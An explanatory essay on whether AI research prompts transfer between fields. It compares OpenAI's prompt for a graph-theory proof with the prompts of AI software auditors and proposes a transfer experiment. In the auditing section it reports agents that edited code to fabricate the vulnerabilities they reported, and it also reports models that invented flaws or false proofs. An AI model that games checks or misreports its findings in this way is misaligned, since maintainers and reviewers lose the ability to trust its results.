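# Whether Prompts and Search Strategies Transfer Between Research Domains in General-Purpose AI Models

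## Prompts, search strategies and what transfer means

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained program that can prove theorems, analyse ciphers, audit software or draft a letter, depending on its prompt, the text someone gives it. The prompt sets the task and often includes instructions for approaching it. Researchers put a lot of work into their prompts and the search strategies they specify, usually with one kind of problem in mind. Transfer means that this work is also useful when the same model is applied to another kind of problem.

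In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory about fifty years old. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, or edges. The conjecture says that if no single edge is the only link between two parts of a graph, then some collection of closed loops runs along every edge exactly twice. OpenAI also released the two-page *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, which states the conjecture, tells the model to assume a proof exists, and sets rules for a search by up to 64 copies of the model at once. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland remarked in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of this text is there to make the model put in the effort.

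If so, little of the text is about graphs, and it should be useful in other fields. Researchers elsewhere soon tried it. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) drew partly on it for a proof in quantum cryptography. *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (Berner, Herr and Jorgensen, 2026) used it as a template in mathematical analysis, and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapted it to machine-learning research. None of the three teams set out to measure what the borrowed text contributed, which is easy to misjudge.

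### The working parts

A small problem known as Knuth's cycles helps illustrate the vocabulary. Take the points of an m × m × m grid and number each coordinate from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, one for each coordinate. Each arrow raises its coordinate by 1, wrapping round from m − 1 to 0. For m = 3, that makes 27 points and 81 arrows. The question is whether the arrows can be sorted into three groups so that each group forms a single round trip through all m³ points. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), there is a simple answer with a complete proof for odd m, but even m was harder.

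Suppose a researcher sets a model to work on the even case. The model is the trained network, which stays the same whatever the subject. The prompt might state the problem and advise the model to find a rule that works for m = 4, 6 and 8 before trying to prove anything. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It runs the programs the model writes, stores its notes, starts further copies of it and keeps the process running in a loop. Researchers usually call a model working inside a harness an agent. *Stellar Colosseum* describes a harness with many agents, built for mathematics and theoretical computer science.

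A search strategy determines how to explore a problem: how many kinds of rule to try in parallel, when to drop one, how to check a candidate, and when to stop. OpenAI wrote its strategy into the prompt, but a programmer could build the same strategy into the harness instead. Anyone who copied only the prompt would then miss the strategy without noticing.

A playbook is a written procedure kept outside both the prompt and the harness, such as a file on how to search for constructions of this sort, which an agent opens when it needs to do so. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) tested something close to a playbook by starting agents in a new domain with written memory and skills from an old one. These agents solved between 2.56 and 5.13 percentage points more tasks than agents that started without them. Both groups kept learning in the new domain, though, so the agents with notes from the old domain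 did not have to rely on those notes alone.

The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. In the grid problem, a short program can check an answer for any one value of m by following each group's arrows and testing whether the path first returns to its starting point after exactly m³ steps, but the program cannot check every even m this way. One multi-agent search found a simple rule for even m and confirmed it by computer up to m = 2000, but there was no general proof at that point. A general proof needs a different verifier, either an expert reader or a proof checker such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

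Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by rewording the prompt, adding tools or allowing more attempts. An evaluator who does this badly will report that a model cannot do something it can. Transfer matters in practice partly because a prompt that works across domains would make good elicitation easy in fields where nobody has yet done the work.

### Four claims about a borrowed prompt

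Someone who says that a mathematics prompt "worked" on ciphers may mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

*Verbatim reuse* is the claim that a prompt's text works unchanged in another domain. OpenAI's full prompt cannot be reused this way because it names the conjecture it was written for. The claim makes sense for standing instructions to which the problem is added separately, including many optimised prompts (prompts improved by repeated trial and scoring, usually by an algorithm).

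*Template reuse* means that a prompt still works when only its task statement is changed. Berner and colleagues came fairly close, although they also cut the number of agents from 64 to five or six.

*Method reuse* is a weaker claim still. Somebody rewrites the text for the new field and keeps only the general approach, as Du and Chung did when they turned a prompt for finding a proof into one for running experiments. This claim is the easiest to satisfy and the hardest to test. Almost any careful research prompt includes advice to try several approaches and check the results, so two good prompts will share a method even if neither was based on the other. The rewriter also brings knowledge of the new field, and any improvement may come from that knowledge instead of the reused method.

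A model may also have *general ability*, meaning it is good at both fields and needs no special prompt in either. This isn't prompt transfer, but it can look exactly like it to an observer who sees only a borrowed prompt followed by a result.

There is a fair amount of evidence that general ability matters a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced results in areas including high-dimensional geometry, group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A month later, OpenAI posted work by an unreleased model on 372 major problems from most areas of mathematics. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. That is a much simpler setup than 64 agents and two pages of rules. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced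 math*, point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, an outsider cannot tell whether the prompt only stated the problem or was much like the July text.

Quantum cryptography offers a closer comparison. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student, and the team of Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai each used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work on unclonable encryption, a way of encrypting a message so that nobody can split the ciphertext into two usable copies. Ragavan let the model run in two-hour stretches and redirected it in between. Ananth and Sahai used a purpose-built harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. The two papers, with the same result, were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart. Two successes are weak evidence that the result depended on the model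 and hardly on the workflow. The problem may also have been close to being solved, because Anne Broadbent and collaborators had already published essentially the construction that the harness run first produced, and its stronger security remained to be proved.

Even in the original case, it is unclear how much the prompt helped. It included an instruction to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, but the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The instruction could still have mattered if the eight hours are counted across all 64 agents, or if it served as encouragement rather than a timetable. Both explanations are guesses without a run that omits the instruction.

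Distinguishing general ability from the other claims requires running the same model on the same new problem twice, once with the borrowed prompt and once with a plain prompt containing only the task statement. If the plain prompt does as well, nothing has transferred, however good the result. A third run, with a generic prompt that gives general advice but nothing from any domain, shows whether the benefit came from the borrowed material or just from telling the model to persist and check its work. These comparisons become more necessary over time, because newer models may already do unprompted what an old prompt had to spell out. Berner and colleagues suspect this is true of the explicit call for subagents, the extra copies of the model that a lead agent directs.

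### Tasks, domains and models

A prompt can also transfer in more than one way. Transfer between tasks means using it on another problem in the same field. Transfer between domains means using it in a different field (the target domain) from the one it was developed in (the source domain). Transfer between models means using it on the same problem with a different model.

A prompt can generalise to other models without generalising to other tasks. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) tested both kinds of transfer with prompts that an algorithm had tuned on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Most of the prompts still brought a meaningful gain when other models used them on the original task, but most brought no such gain when Qwen3-8B used them on a new task. For example, a prompt tuned for questions that require chaining facts together scored 10.0 on a test of judging whether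 claims are supported.

Prompts do not automatically transfer between models either. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on a weaker model raised the puzzle accuracy of a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 14.49% to 17.59%, but the benefit varied with the model receiving the prompt. The paper separately tested whether puzzle prompts help a model play against an opponent, which is a different task.

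Real cases of reuse tend to mix the directions of transfer. In *Graph Puzzles III.1*, Ulyanov (2026) obtained a proof of Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture, another problem in graph theory, from two runs of a prompt similar to OpenAI's. Ulyanov changed the model as well as the task, using GPT-5.6 Pro where OpenAI had used Sol Ultra, and added a couple of hints.

The word "domain" can also be misleading. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) reports "cross-domain transfer" between MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both contain mathematics problems with short final answers, so by the definitions above this is transfer between tasks. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) examines a larger shift, from competition mathematics to tests that include programming and multi-step question answering, and it changes the model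 only in a separate experiment. Readers who see "cross-domain transfer" in an abstract therefore need to check what the source and target were.

### What makes two domains far apart

Research domains differ most obviously in subject matter, but they also differ in what an answer looks like and how to tell whether it is right, and a prompt contains assumptions about these too. Five points seem to matter most, and theorem proving, cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers) and software auditing differ on all of them.

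| | Theorem proving | Cryptanalysis | Software auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Definitions, theorems and past attempts in one branch of mathematics | Algebra, number theory, statistics; the cipher's design and known attacks on its relatives | Programming languages, common kinds of flaw, the workings of this particular code |
| Form of an answer | An argument that covers every case | A recovered message or key, or a method of attack with an estimate of its cost | The location of a flaw, with evidence that the program misbehaves |
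| Verifier | Proof checker or expert readers | Trial decryption; for attacks too costly to run, a test on a weakened version and expert analysis | A running test, then the maintainers' view of whether the flaw matters |
| Cost of a false positive | Reviewers' time; later work resting on a false theorem | Reviewers' time; needless replacement of a sound cipher | Maintainers' time, multiplied by the number of reports |
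| Is a solution known to exist? | Not for an open conjecture, which may be false | Yes for a genuine coded message; usually not for a practical attack on a modern cipher | Rarely, unless testers planted a flaw |

The verifier probably deserves the most attention, because a search strategy depends on it at every step. The instruction "continue until a candidate survives checking" works only where the checking is reliable. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In the organisers' own trials, models of the time confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

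Newer models do far better, and Lean removes much of the doubt where it is used. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14. But a proof checker checks only the claims someone has formalized. The Lean code that Ananth and colleagues released proves that their encryption scheme is correct and secure, but not that it runs efficiently, which was one of the scheme's aims.

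The effect of an instruction can depend on whether a solution exists. OpenAI told its model to assume that a proof existed and to return only a complete one. If the conjecture is true, this does no harm and may keep the model from giving up early. But if an agent is told to assume that sound software has a flaw and to return only a complete finding, every answer it is allowed to give is wrong. A maintainer then has to spend time on each false report, unless running a test rules it out first.

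Two research domains can differ in one respect and be similar in another. Proving a theorem in Lean and auditing a program against a running test require quite different knowledge, but in both an agent can find out quickly and fairly reliably when it has failed. Reading an old coded letter and attacking a modern cipher are both cryptanalysis, but only the letter is certain to have an answer. Advice about when to stop should therefore transfer better from Lean to auditing than from old letters to modern ciphers.

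## Which parts of a research prompt belong to its domain

OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture is a little under 700 words long. About the first third sets out the problem and what would count as solving it, and the rest is about how to run the search. These parts only roughly separate the graph theory from the instructions that could transfer to other domains. The search rules include some graph theory, and the early instruction to assume that a proof exists doesn't mention graphs but makes sense only for certain kinds of problem.

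Sorting the instructions by the failure each one prevents works better. An instruction is general if that failure occurs in most kinds of research and the wording fits unchanged. It is adaptable if the failure occurs elsewhere but the wording, or some fact the instruction relies on, has to change. It is tied to graph theory if it has no meaning outside that subject.

### OpenAI's prompt, part by part

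The problem statement is specific to graph theory. OpenAI spells out that two points may have several edges between them, that two such edges make a cycle, that the graph may be in separate pieces, and that a graph without edges has an empty cover. Without these details, a model could prove a slightly different theorem and report success. The wording is useless in another field, but settling borderline cases before the search starts is worth copying.

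The limits on web search at the end of the prompt reinforce the assumption that a complete proof exists. The model may look up background and standard theorems, but not a solution or whether the conjecture is still open. It also may not answer that the conjecture is open. The Decoder points out that the assumption rules out the model's most likely honest answer. The instructions address a failure that seems to be common. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have seen models avoid a hard problem by citing the people who failed to solve it. Both instructions are adaptable because whether they make sense depends on facts about the problem. The search limit also helps ensure that a proof is the model's own work, which matters much more to someone testing a model than to someone who just wants the answer.

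OpenAI then lists six things that do not count. Three are specific to this conjecture: proofs for special classes of graph, covers that use some edges more or less than twice, and variants that restrict the length or choice of cycles. The other three would apply to most of mathematics with little change: a reduction to another unproved conjecture, a computer check up to some fixed size, and a suspected counterexample without proof. Every field has results that look like an answer but fall short of one, so the list could be adapted to other fields, though someone who knows the field would have to identify those results.

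OpenAI lets the model use up to 64 agents at once and forbids it to assign a fixed number to each strategy. This instruction isn't specific to any research domain, but it refers to a feature of OpenAI's own harness, so anyone with different software has to rewrite it even for another graph problem.

The rules for first attempts are general too. The agents start from different approaches, most of them are not told which approach is currently favoured, and they share an idea only once it is developed enough to show its weaknesses. These rules keep all 64 agents from pursuing the same approach because it looks promising, only to find that it fails. The list of suggested starting points is only partly general. Invariants (quantities that stay the same as an object changes) are useful throughout mathematics, while flow formulations and embeddings are ways of looking at graphs.

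The lead agent keeps a registry of approaches to check whether the agents differ. It groups agents by the mathematical idea they use, ignoring differences in wording. When too many agents are in one group, it moves some to other approaches. The registry can be adapted to other fields, but each field needs its own definition of "the same idea."

The rule for blocked routes deals with a subtler failure. A mathematician can often reduce a conjecture to a lemma, or helper result, that is just as hard to prove, which feels like progress but isn't. OpenAI therefore tells the model to mark such a route as blocked and to reopen it only for a materially new mechanism, invariant or construction. The rule is adaptable, but it risks closing a promising route. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, suspects that the key step in the proof was a small, counterintuitive twist on an obvious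 approach that a person would have tried once and dropped. If he is right, an agent that closed routes too readily could have missed the proof. A looser version of the rule could easily do such harm, though this one may not have, because it applies only to routes that have run into a missing lemma.

The instruction to check proofs adversarially is general, but most of its checklist is specialised. Some agents must attack every candidate proof, looking for edges not covered exactly twice, closed paths that repeat an edge and so are not cycles, and bridges accidentally introduced by a simplification. Only the last item on the list, a circular argument that relies on an equivalent form of the conjecture, applies to proofs in general. Another rule can be used unchanged in any domain. It requires agents to return concrete results and the lead agent to reject status reports, vague optimism and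 claims that an unproved step is "routine".

The eight-hour minimum is general in its wording, though the number means little without knowing how fast the harness works.

The text also contradicts itself, which matters to anyone copying it. OpenAI allows the model, if no proof survives, to report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact gap that remains, but a few lines later forbids returning any partial result or missing lemma. The contradiction made no difference to a run that succeeded. In a field where many searches should find nothing, the choice of which instruction to keep may matter more than anything else in the prompt.

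### What software auditors report

Software auditors have been writing long prompts for the same kinds of model. In Patch the Planet, a project run with OpenAI, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The first week produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026).

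The engineers mostly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its /goal feature, which keeps the agent working towards a stated success condition. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* recommends describing a valid result in as many words as necessary and saying almost nothing about how to find it. Even when an engineer wants the agent to use a particular technique, naming it is enough.

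Most of the definition comes from a threat model, a file that describes who might attack the software, what that person controls and what they should not be able to do. The engineers referred to one in almost every goal. One of their worst prompts only asked the agent to find bugs in a named project. The agent had no criterion for finishing, so it kept running and reporting bugs that had no practical effect.

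*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an audit of zlib, a widely used compression library, in which nobody told the model how to search. The model chose not to read the code, on the grounds that such heavily reviewed code would not repay the effort. Instead it built tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of unusual inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Early on it found a real crash, determined that the crash required an extraordinarily unlikely set-up, and moved on to more serious flaws. Trail of Bits attributes the value of the exercise to automation and a strict definition of a reportable finding. The firm also notes that earlier models, given the same goal, tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. The advice to leave the search method open may therefore suit only models that can choose an effective one.

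The engineers also learned to ask each agent for only one outcome. When they asked an agent for both bugs and thorough coverage of the code, it did one far better than the other. For zlib, they had Codex pick the five most promising areas, started a separate session for each, and added one open-ended session to explore the rest of the code. If a session reported "no bugs found", they treated this as an intermediate result and told the agent to continue.

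The results depended on how precisely the engineers described the target. When they gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, it found none. When they cut the description to one sentence about the type of bug, it found many. Trail of Bits reported nine of these, and the maintainers had already fixed three. Part of this difference may not come from the prompt, because a broad type of bug has more instances than an exact root cause, which may have no others. The firm still applied this lesson in its later work. For the Rust compiler, it gave each agent a one-sentence description of one old bug, and every Rust bug the firm submitted came from that process.

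*Project Glasswing* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that a model loses focus when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository. It does better when told to look for one kind of flaw in a specific function and given a description of the system and of what earlier agents covered. Cloudflare runs about fifty of these narrow tasks at once. This is compatible with the failure of the Trail of Bits prompt, which specified the flaw itself, because Cloudflare specifies the place and the kind of flaw but leaves the agent to discover the flaw.

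Cloudflare's other main practice is a separate validator, an agent with a different prompt that tries to disprove each finding and cannot file any of its own. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) says this became necessary because agents edited the source code to make their attacks work, then reported the flaws they had created. They also wrote tests showing that a function designed to run commands did so, and reported this as a critical flaw. To file a finding, an agent must now state its threat model and supply a test that works on the unmodified code. Of 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 survived validation. The rest included duplicates and findings that still needed reproducing, so not all of them were false.

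Cloudflare has released its audit playbook, *security-audit*, and several of its rules are close to OpenAI's. The lead agent records which parts of the code have been searched for which kinds of flaw. A claim that a validator has rejected stays rejected until the evidence changes. The playbook also warns against using earlier findings as examples, because they anchor the next search.

These are practitioners' accounts of what worked for them, and neither company ran the same audit with and without each practice. Trail of Bits was also writing about a partner's product. The accounts are good evidence of how auditors work but weaker evidence of how much each practice contributes.

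### Where the two sets of practice meet

| Part of OpenAI's prompt | Does it belong to graph theory? | Nearest practice in auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact problem statement | Tied to graph theory | A threat model |
| Assume that a proof exists | Adaptable, where a solution surely exists | None |
| List of what does not count | Adaptable | Rules for rejecting a finding |
| Up to 64 agents, with no fixed assignment | General, if the harness allows it | About fifty narrow tasks at once at Cloudflare |
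| Varied, independent first attempts | General, though some suggested methods are graph theory | Separate sessions for separate areas; no earlier findings as examples |
| Registry of approaches | Adaptable | A ledger of areas and kinds of flaw |
| Rule for blocked routes | Adaptable | Rejected claims stay closed until the evidence changes |
| Adversarial checking | General, with a checklist tied to graph theory | Validators that cannot file findings |
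| Eight-hour minimum | General | "No bugs found" as an intermediate result at Trail of Bits |
| Limits on web search | Adaptable | The reverse: agents look up known flaws to avoid duplicates |

Most of the search rules have a close counterpart in auditing. However, the auditing ledger can also show how much of the search is done, because an auditor can list the parts of a program and the common kinds of flaw. Nobody can list every possible idea for a proof, so the registry can only show where agents are crowding.

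Auditors also need several things that OpenAI's prompt does not contain. A search for a proof ends when it finds a correct one, but an audit can produce hundreds of true findings, so somebody has to merge duplicates, rank the findings by severity, and work out whether an outsider could reach each flaw in practice. Auditors also need a sealed environment to run untrusted code. Trail of Bits has a person check every Rust finding before it goes to the maintainers.

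The two sets of rules converged, so their resemblance doesn't show that anyone transferred a prompt from one field to the other. Cloudflare published both of its accounts before OpenAI released its prompt in July 2026, so it cannot have copied that text. A simpler explanation is that agents fail in similar ways whatever they work on. They pursue the same idea, approve their own work and stop early, so people who run many of them end up writing similar rules. Even within Trail of Bits, engineers arrived at the same techniques independently. The models may also have contributed to the resemblance, since Trail of Bits lets Codex draft its goals and Cloudflare used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to improve its harness.

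Convergence gives some reason to think these functions are useful in both fields. But it can't show that a prompt written for one field would help in the other, especially if the whole prompt is copied unchanged.

### Assuming that the answer exists

A direct copy fails most clearly with the instruction to assume that a proof exists. In an audit, the literal equivalent is to assume that the program contains a serious flaw. That assumption may be false, and the person writing the prompt usually has no way of knowing. If it is false, the instruction pushes the model to invent a flaw in sound code.

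Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", usually with hedges such as "possibly" or "in theory".

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the same code with different surrounding text. One test set had 435 flawed C and C++ samples and 435 matching samples without the flaw. Asking the models to look for violations of secure coding guidelines, rather than asking neutrally whether the code was safe, raised the share of flawed samples they caught by 16 percentage points on average. But for seven of the eight models, false alarms rose more than detections did. Across all the models and wordings in the study, each extra percentage point of detection came with 0.994 points of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to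 a volume knob, because the models became more willing to call code vulnerable but no better at telling which code was.

The tested condition closest to "assume there is a flaw" was a statement that an automated analysis had already marked the code as vulnerable. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by 28 points and its false alarm rate by 32, compared with a statement that the analysis had marked the code as safe. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when told that the code was vulnerable, so the direction of the effect isn't consistent across models. When models changed their verdict to "vulnerable", they often named a flaw that wasn't there.

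Those models gave a quick verdict without running anything. Requiring an agent to produce a working test would catch many of its false alarms, which is probably why auditors can use prompts that insist on a finding. Trail of Bits published a goal that requires the agent to find exactly one critical flaw in a software library, with no stopping condition if none exists. The goal also requires a safe demonstration and rules out findings that depend on access an attacker would not have. If the library has no such flaw, an agent that follows these instructions will keep searching until someone stops it, which wastes money but spares the maintainers a false report.

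Assuming that a statement is true can backfire in mathematics too. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a theorem about the spanning trees of a graph in which one of the two directions is false. When asked to prove it, several models made up facts about graphs to complete the proof. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the statement was false and then claimed to prove a different false statement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reported that models still frequently claimed to prove false research statements, even though the best of them, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. Newer models may make this mistake less often. OpenAI's prompt relied on the conjecture being true, and on the adversarial agents to catch the model's error if it was false.

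An auditor can address the agent's original failure of giving up too early without asserting anything that might be false. The auditor can tell the agent in the prompt that earlier reviewers may have missed things and that a lack of known flaws is no reason to stop, since both statements are true even when the software is sound.

### Adapting a prompt in four steps

Adapting a prompt means checking, for each instruction, what failure it prevents, whether that failure occurs in the new field, and whether all its assumptions still hold there. The answers determine whether to keep, translate or delete the instruction. Additions come last. Turning OpenAI's prompt into one for auditing your own software would go roughly as follows.

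1. **Keep** the instructions whose failure and wording both carry over. These include varied and independent first attempts, late exchange of ideas, a separate agent that attacks each result, and the refusal to accept vague reports. "Do not stop after the first wave fails" can stay as well, as long as the prompt also says what a legitimate ending looks like.

2. **Translate** the instructions whose function carries over but whose content does not. The problem statement becomes a threat model. The list of what does not count becomes a list of findings to reject, such as a crash that no outsider can trigger or a departure from good practice with no consequence. The registry becomes a ledger of areas and kinds of flaw, and a blocked route becomes a rejected claim that needs new evidence. The checklist for adversarial agents has to be rebuilt from the mistakes that agents make in audits, such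 as testing an altered copy of the code. The eight hours can become a minimum amount of coverage, with a limit on spending.

3. **Delete** whatever rests on a fact that no longer holds. The assumption that an answer exists goes, and so does the ban on partial results. The ban on looking up existing solutions goes too, because an auditor needs to know which flaws others have already reported. These deletions are specific to the target. Someone trying to read a genuine coded letter could keep the assumption.

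4. **Add** what the new field needs and the old one did not. For an audit, this means checks for duplicates, reachability and severity, a sealed environment for running code, and a person who approves reports before they go out. It also means an honest way to finish. Cloudflare allows two endings, a complete set of validated reports or a run marked incomplete with the reason. A suspicion that depends on facts outside the source code, such as how the owner has configured a server, gets the status "needs validation" and no severity rating.

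Trail of Bits has a useful check for a finished prompt. Before the run starts, it asks Codex to find and close any loopholes that would let a model satisfy the goal without doing the work. Rewording the prompt doesn't close all of them. Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it, so the engineers built a tool that records which lines it has read.

It also helps to record which instructions fell under which step, because the translated and added ones reflect the adapter's own knowledge of the new field. Cloudflare tests every change to its prompts on a dedicated repository to see whether it affects coverage. Someone who has borrowed a prompt can do a similar test, running the prompt once with the inherited instructions and once with only the new ones.

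## Designing and scoring a transfer experiment

Removing the borrowed instructions from a prompt shows what they add to one piece of work, but judging transfer between two domains requires comparing several prompts on enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose a team has developed a prompt for proving theorems in Lean and wants to know whether it also helps the same model audit software. The team creates the target tasks by planting one flaw in each of 100 small programs. An agent solves a task if it writes a test that exposes the flaw.

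### The procedure

1. **Fix the model, the harness and the budget.** Every prompt should run on the same version of the same model. In a few cases in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, a model did better with a prompt tuned for another model than with its own. The harness should stay the same too, except for tools that a domain cannot do without, such as Lean for proofs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), harnesses built for one benchmark consistently beat general-purpose ones running the same models. If only one prompt had a specialised harness, the team would credit the prompt with gains that came from the software. The budget covers money, time, attempts and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

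2. **Choose the source and target tasks.** The plain prompt should solve some of them but leave plenty of room for improvement. The team also needs a separate set of sound programs, to catch a prompt that only makes the agent readier to report flaws. However many tasks the team uses, they come from one pair of domains. A good result supports a claim about Lean and auditing, and says little about other pairs.

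3. **Develop the prompts on separate training tasks.** The Lean prompt and the auditing prompt should get equal effort, with the same number of drafts and example tasks. Otherwise a neglected auditing prompt will make the Lean prompt look almost as good as a specialised one. The final test tasks must play no part in this work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided 89 command-line tasks into 45 for improving a harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the test. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) likewise keeps 300 tasks per benchmark that only score the design already selected.

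4. **Run every prompt on the held-out target tasks.** Each prompt gets the same 100 programs, several times each. Mixing the order of the runs means that an outage or a silent update to the model affects all the prompts alike. With four prompts and five runs per program, this comes to 2,000 runs.

5. **Score the results.** The team should settle the scoring rules before it sees any results, including what to do with crashed runs. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures and did not drop them. Anyone who grades answers by hand should not know which prompt produced them.

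6. **Repeat in the reverse direction.** The team now tries the auditing prompt on held-out Lean theorems, alongside the Lean prompt and the two baselines. This also shows whether the Lean prompt helps with Lean. If it adds nothing there, it had nothing to transfer. If each prompt does about as well in the other's field as in its own, most of their value is probably general.

An agent's success varies from run to run, so a team that tries many drafts of a prompt on a few tasks and keeps the best will keep some lucky ones. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three algorithms that rewrite an agent's playbook, using at most 30 tasks to choose between versions. A rule that accepted any version with a higher score would accept an exact copy of the old one 24% to 41% of the time. Requiring a version to win twice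 cut this to between 6% and 17% in simulation, though it also rejected some real improvements.

The same luck can distort a measure of transfer. If the team scored the auditing prompt on the same tasks it used to choose that prompt, the score would be too high, and the Lean prompt would look worse by comparison than it is.

### Why four arms

An arm is one of the conditions an experiment compares. Here, each arm is one prompt. The scores in this table are invented, and the rest of the example uses them.

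| Arm | What the agent receives | Programs solved out of 100 | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The task statement | 20 | The model could already do this |
| Generic | The task statement and general advice | 28 | Any sensible advice would have helped as much |
| Source | The Lean prompt with a new task statement | 32 | None: this is the prompt under test |
| Target | A prompt developed for auditing | 40 | No prompt makes a difference on these tasks |

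Experimenters often leave out the generic arm, which can change the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues included one when they tested a DeepSeek model on a set of business tasks. The model succeeded 36.4% of the time without a playbook, 45.0% with a generic handwritten one, and 44.2% with a version that one of the algorithms had optimised. Without the generic arm, the optimisation would seem to have raised the success rate by almost eight percentage points.

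The generic prompt is also the hardest to write fairly, because much of a good research prompt is already general, as the breakdown of OpenAI's prompt showed. A generic prompt that includes varied first attempts and adversarial checking will match most of the Lean prompt's content, while one that contains only an instruction to be careful will make the Lean prompt look more distinctive than it is. No version is neutral, so the team should publish the text. It also helps if the generic prompt's author has not seen the source prompt and writes something of similar length.

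The target arm matters most when the source prompt fails. If the model solves 20 programs with the Lean prompt and 40 with the auditing prompt, then prompts can help with these programs, but the Lean prompt doesn't. If it solves about 20 with either, the tasks may not respond to prompts at all. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason changing the harness had so little effect on their command-line benchmark, where a basic prompt and a single tool were enough for most of the solvable tasks.

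### Transfer gain and transfer ratio

Let P, G, S and T be the percentages of target tasks that the agent solves with the plain, generic, source and target prompts. Then:

- Transfer gain: Δ = S − P
- Transfer ratio: R = (S − P) / (T − P)
- Negative transfer: Δ < 0

In the example, the transfer gain is 32 − 20 = 12 points and the transfer ratio is 12/20 = 0.60. The Lean prompt provides 60% of the benefit of a prompt written for auditing.

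However, the generic prompt gains 8 of those 12 points without any help from Lean. Using the generic prompt as the baseline gives a different ratio:

- (S − G) / (T − G) = (32 − 28) / (40 − 28) = 4/12 = 0.33

Both figures are correct. The 0.60 is useful to someone who has a Lean prompt and no time to write another, but a claim that experience with theorems carries over to auditing has to rely on the 0.33. If a paper reports "60% transfer" without naming its baseline, readers can't tell which claim the result supports.

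A source prompt can also be a poor choice even when its transfer gain is positive. If the model had solved 25 programs with the Lean prompt, its score would have been 5 points above the plain prompt's but 3 points below the generic prompt's. If it had solved only 15, transfer would have been negative, with a gain of −5 points and a ratio of −0.25.

### How certain the gain is

The agent ran with both prompts on the same programs, so the team can compare the results program by program. If the agent solved 14 programs with both prompts, 18 with only the Lean prompt, 6 with only the plain prompt and 62 with neither, then the Lean prompt did better on 18 programs and worse on 6.

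For w wins and l losses on n tasks, the gain as a fraction is d = (w − l)/n. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could move it, is:

- SE = √( ((w + l)/n − d²) / n )

The standard error here is √((0.24 − 0.0144)/100) = 0.0475, or 4.75 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, so it runs from about 3 to 21 points. The Lean prompt probably helps, but its gain could be trivial or larger than the 20 points measured for the auditing prompt.

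Pairing the results narrows the interval. If the team had only the two totals, 20 and 32, it would run from almost exactly zero to 24 points. Another check, the exact McNemar test, ignores the 76 programs on which the prompts did equally well. It calculates how often 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, which is about 2.3% of the time. If the team had tried three target domains and reported the best, the evidence would be weaker, and the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, would raise that 2.3% to about 7%.

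Even the paired interval is probably a little too narrow. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages follow a bell curve when there are enough data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations and found that with 100 tasks, a nominal 95% interval for a single model's score contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Paired comparisons on small sets had similar problems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which take only a few lines of code.

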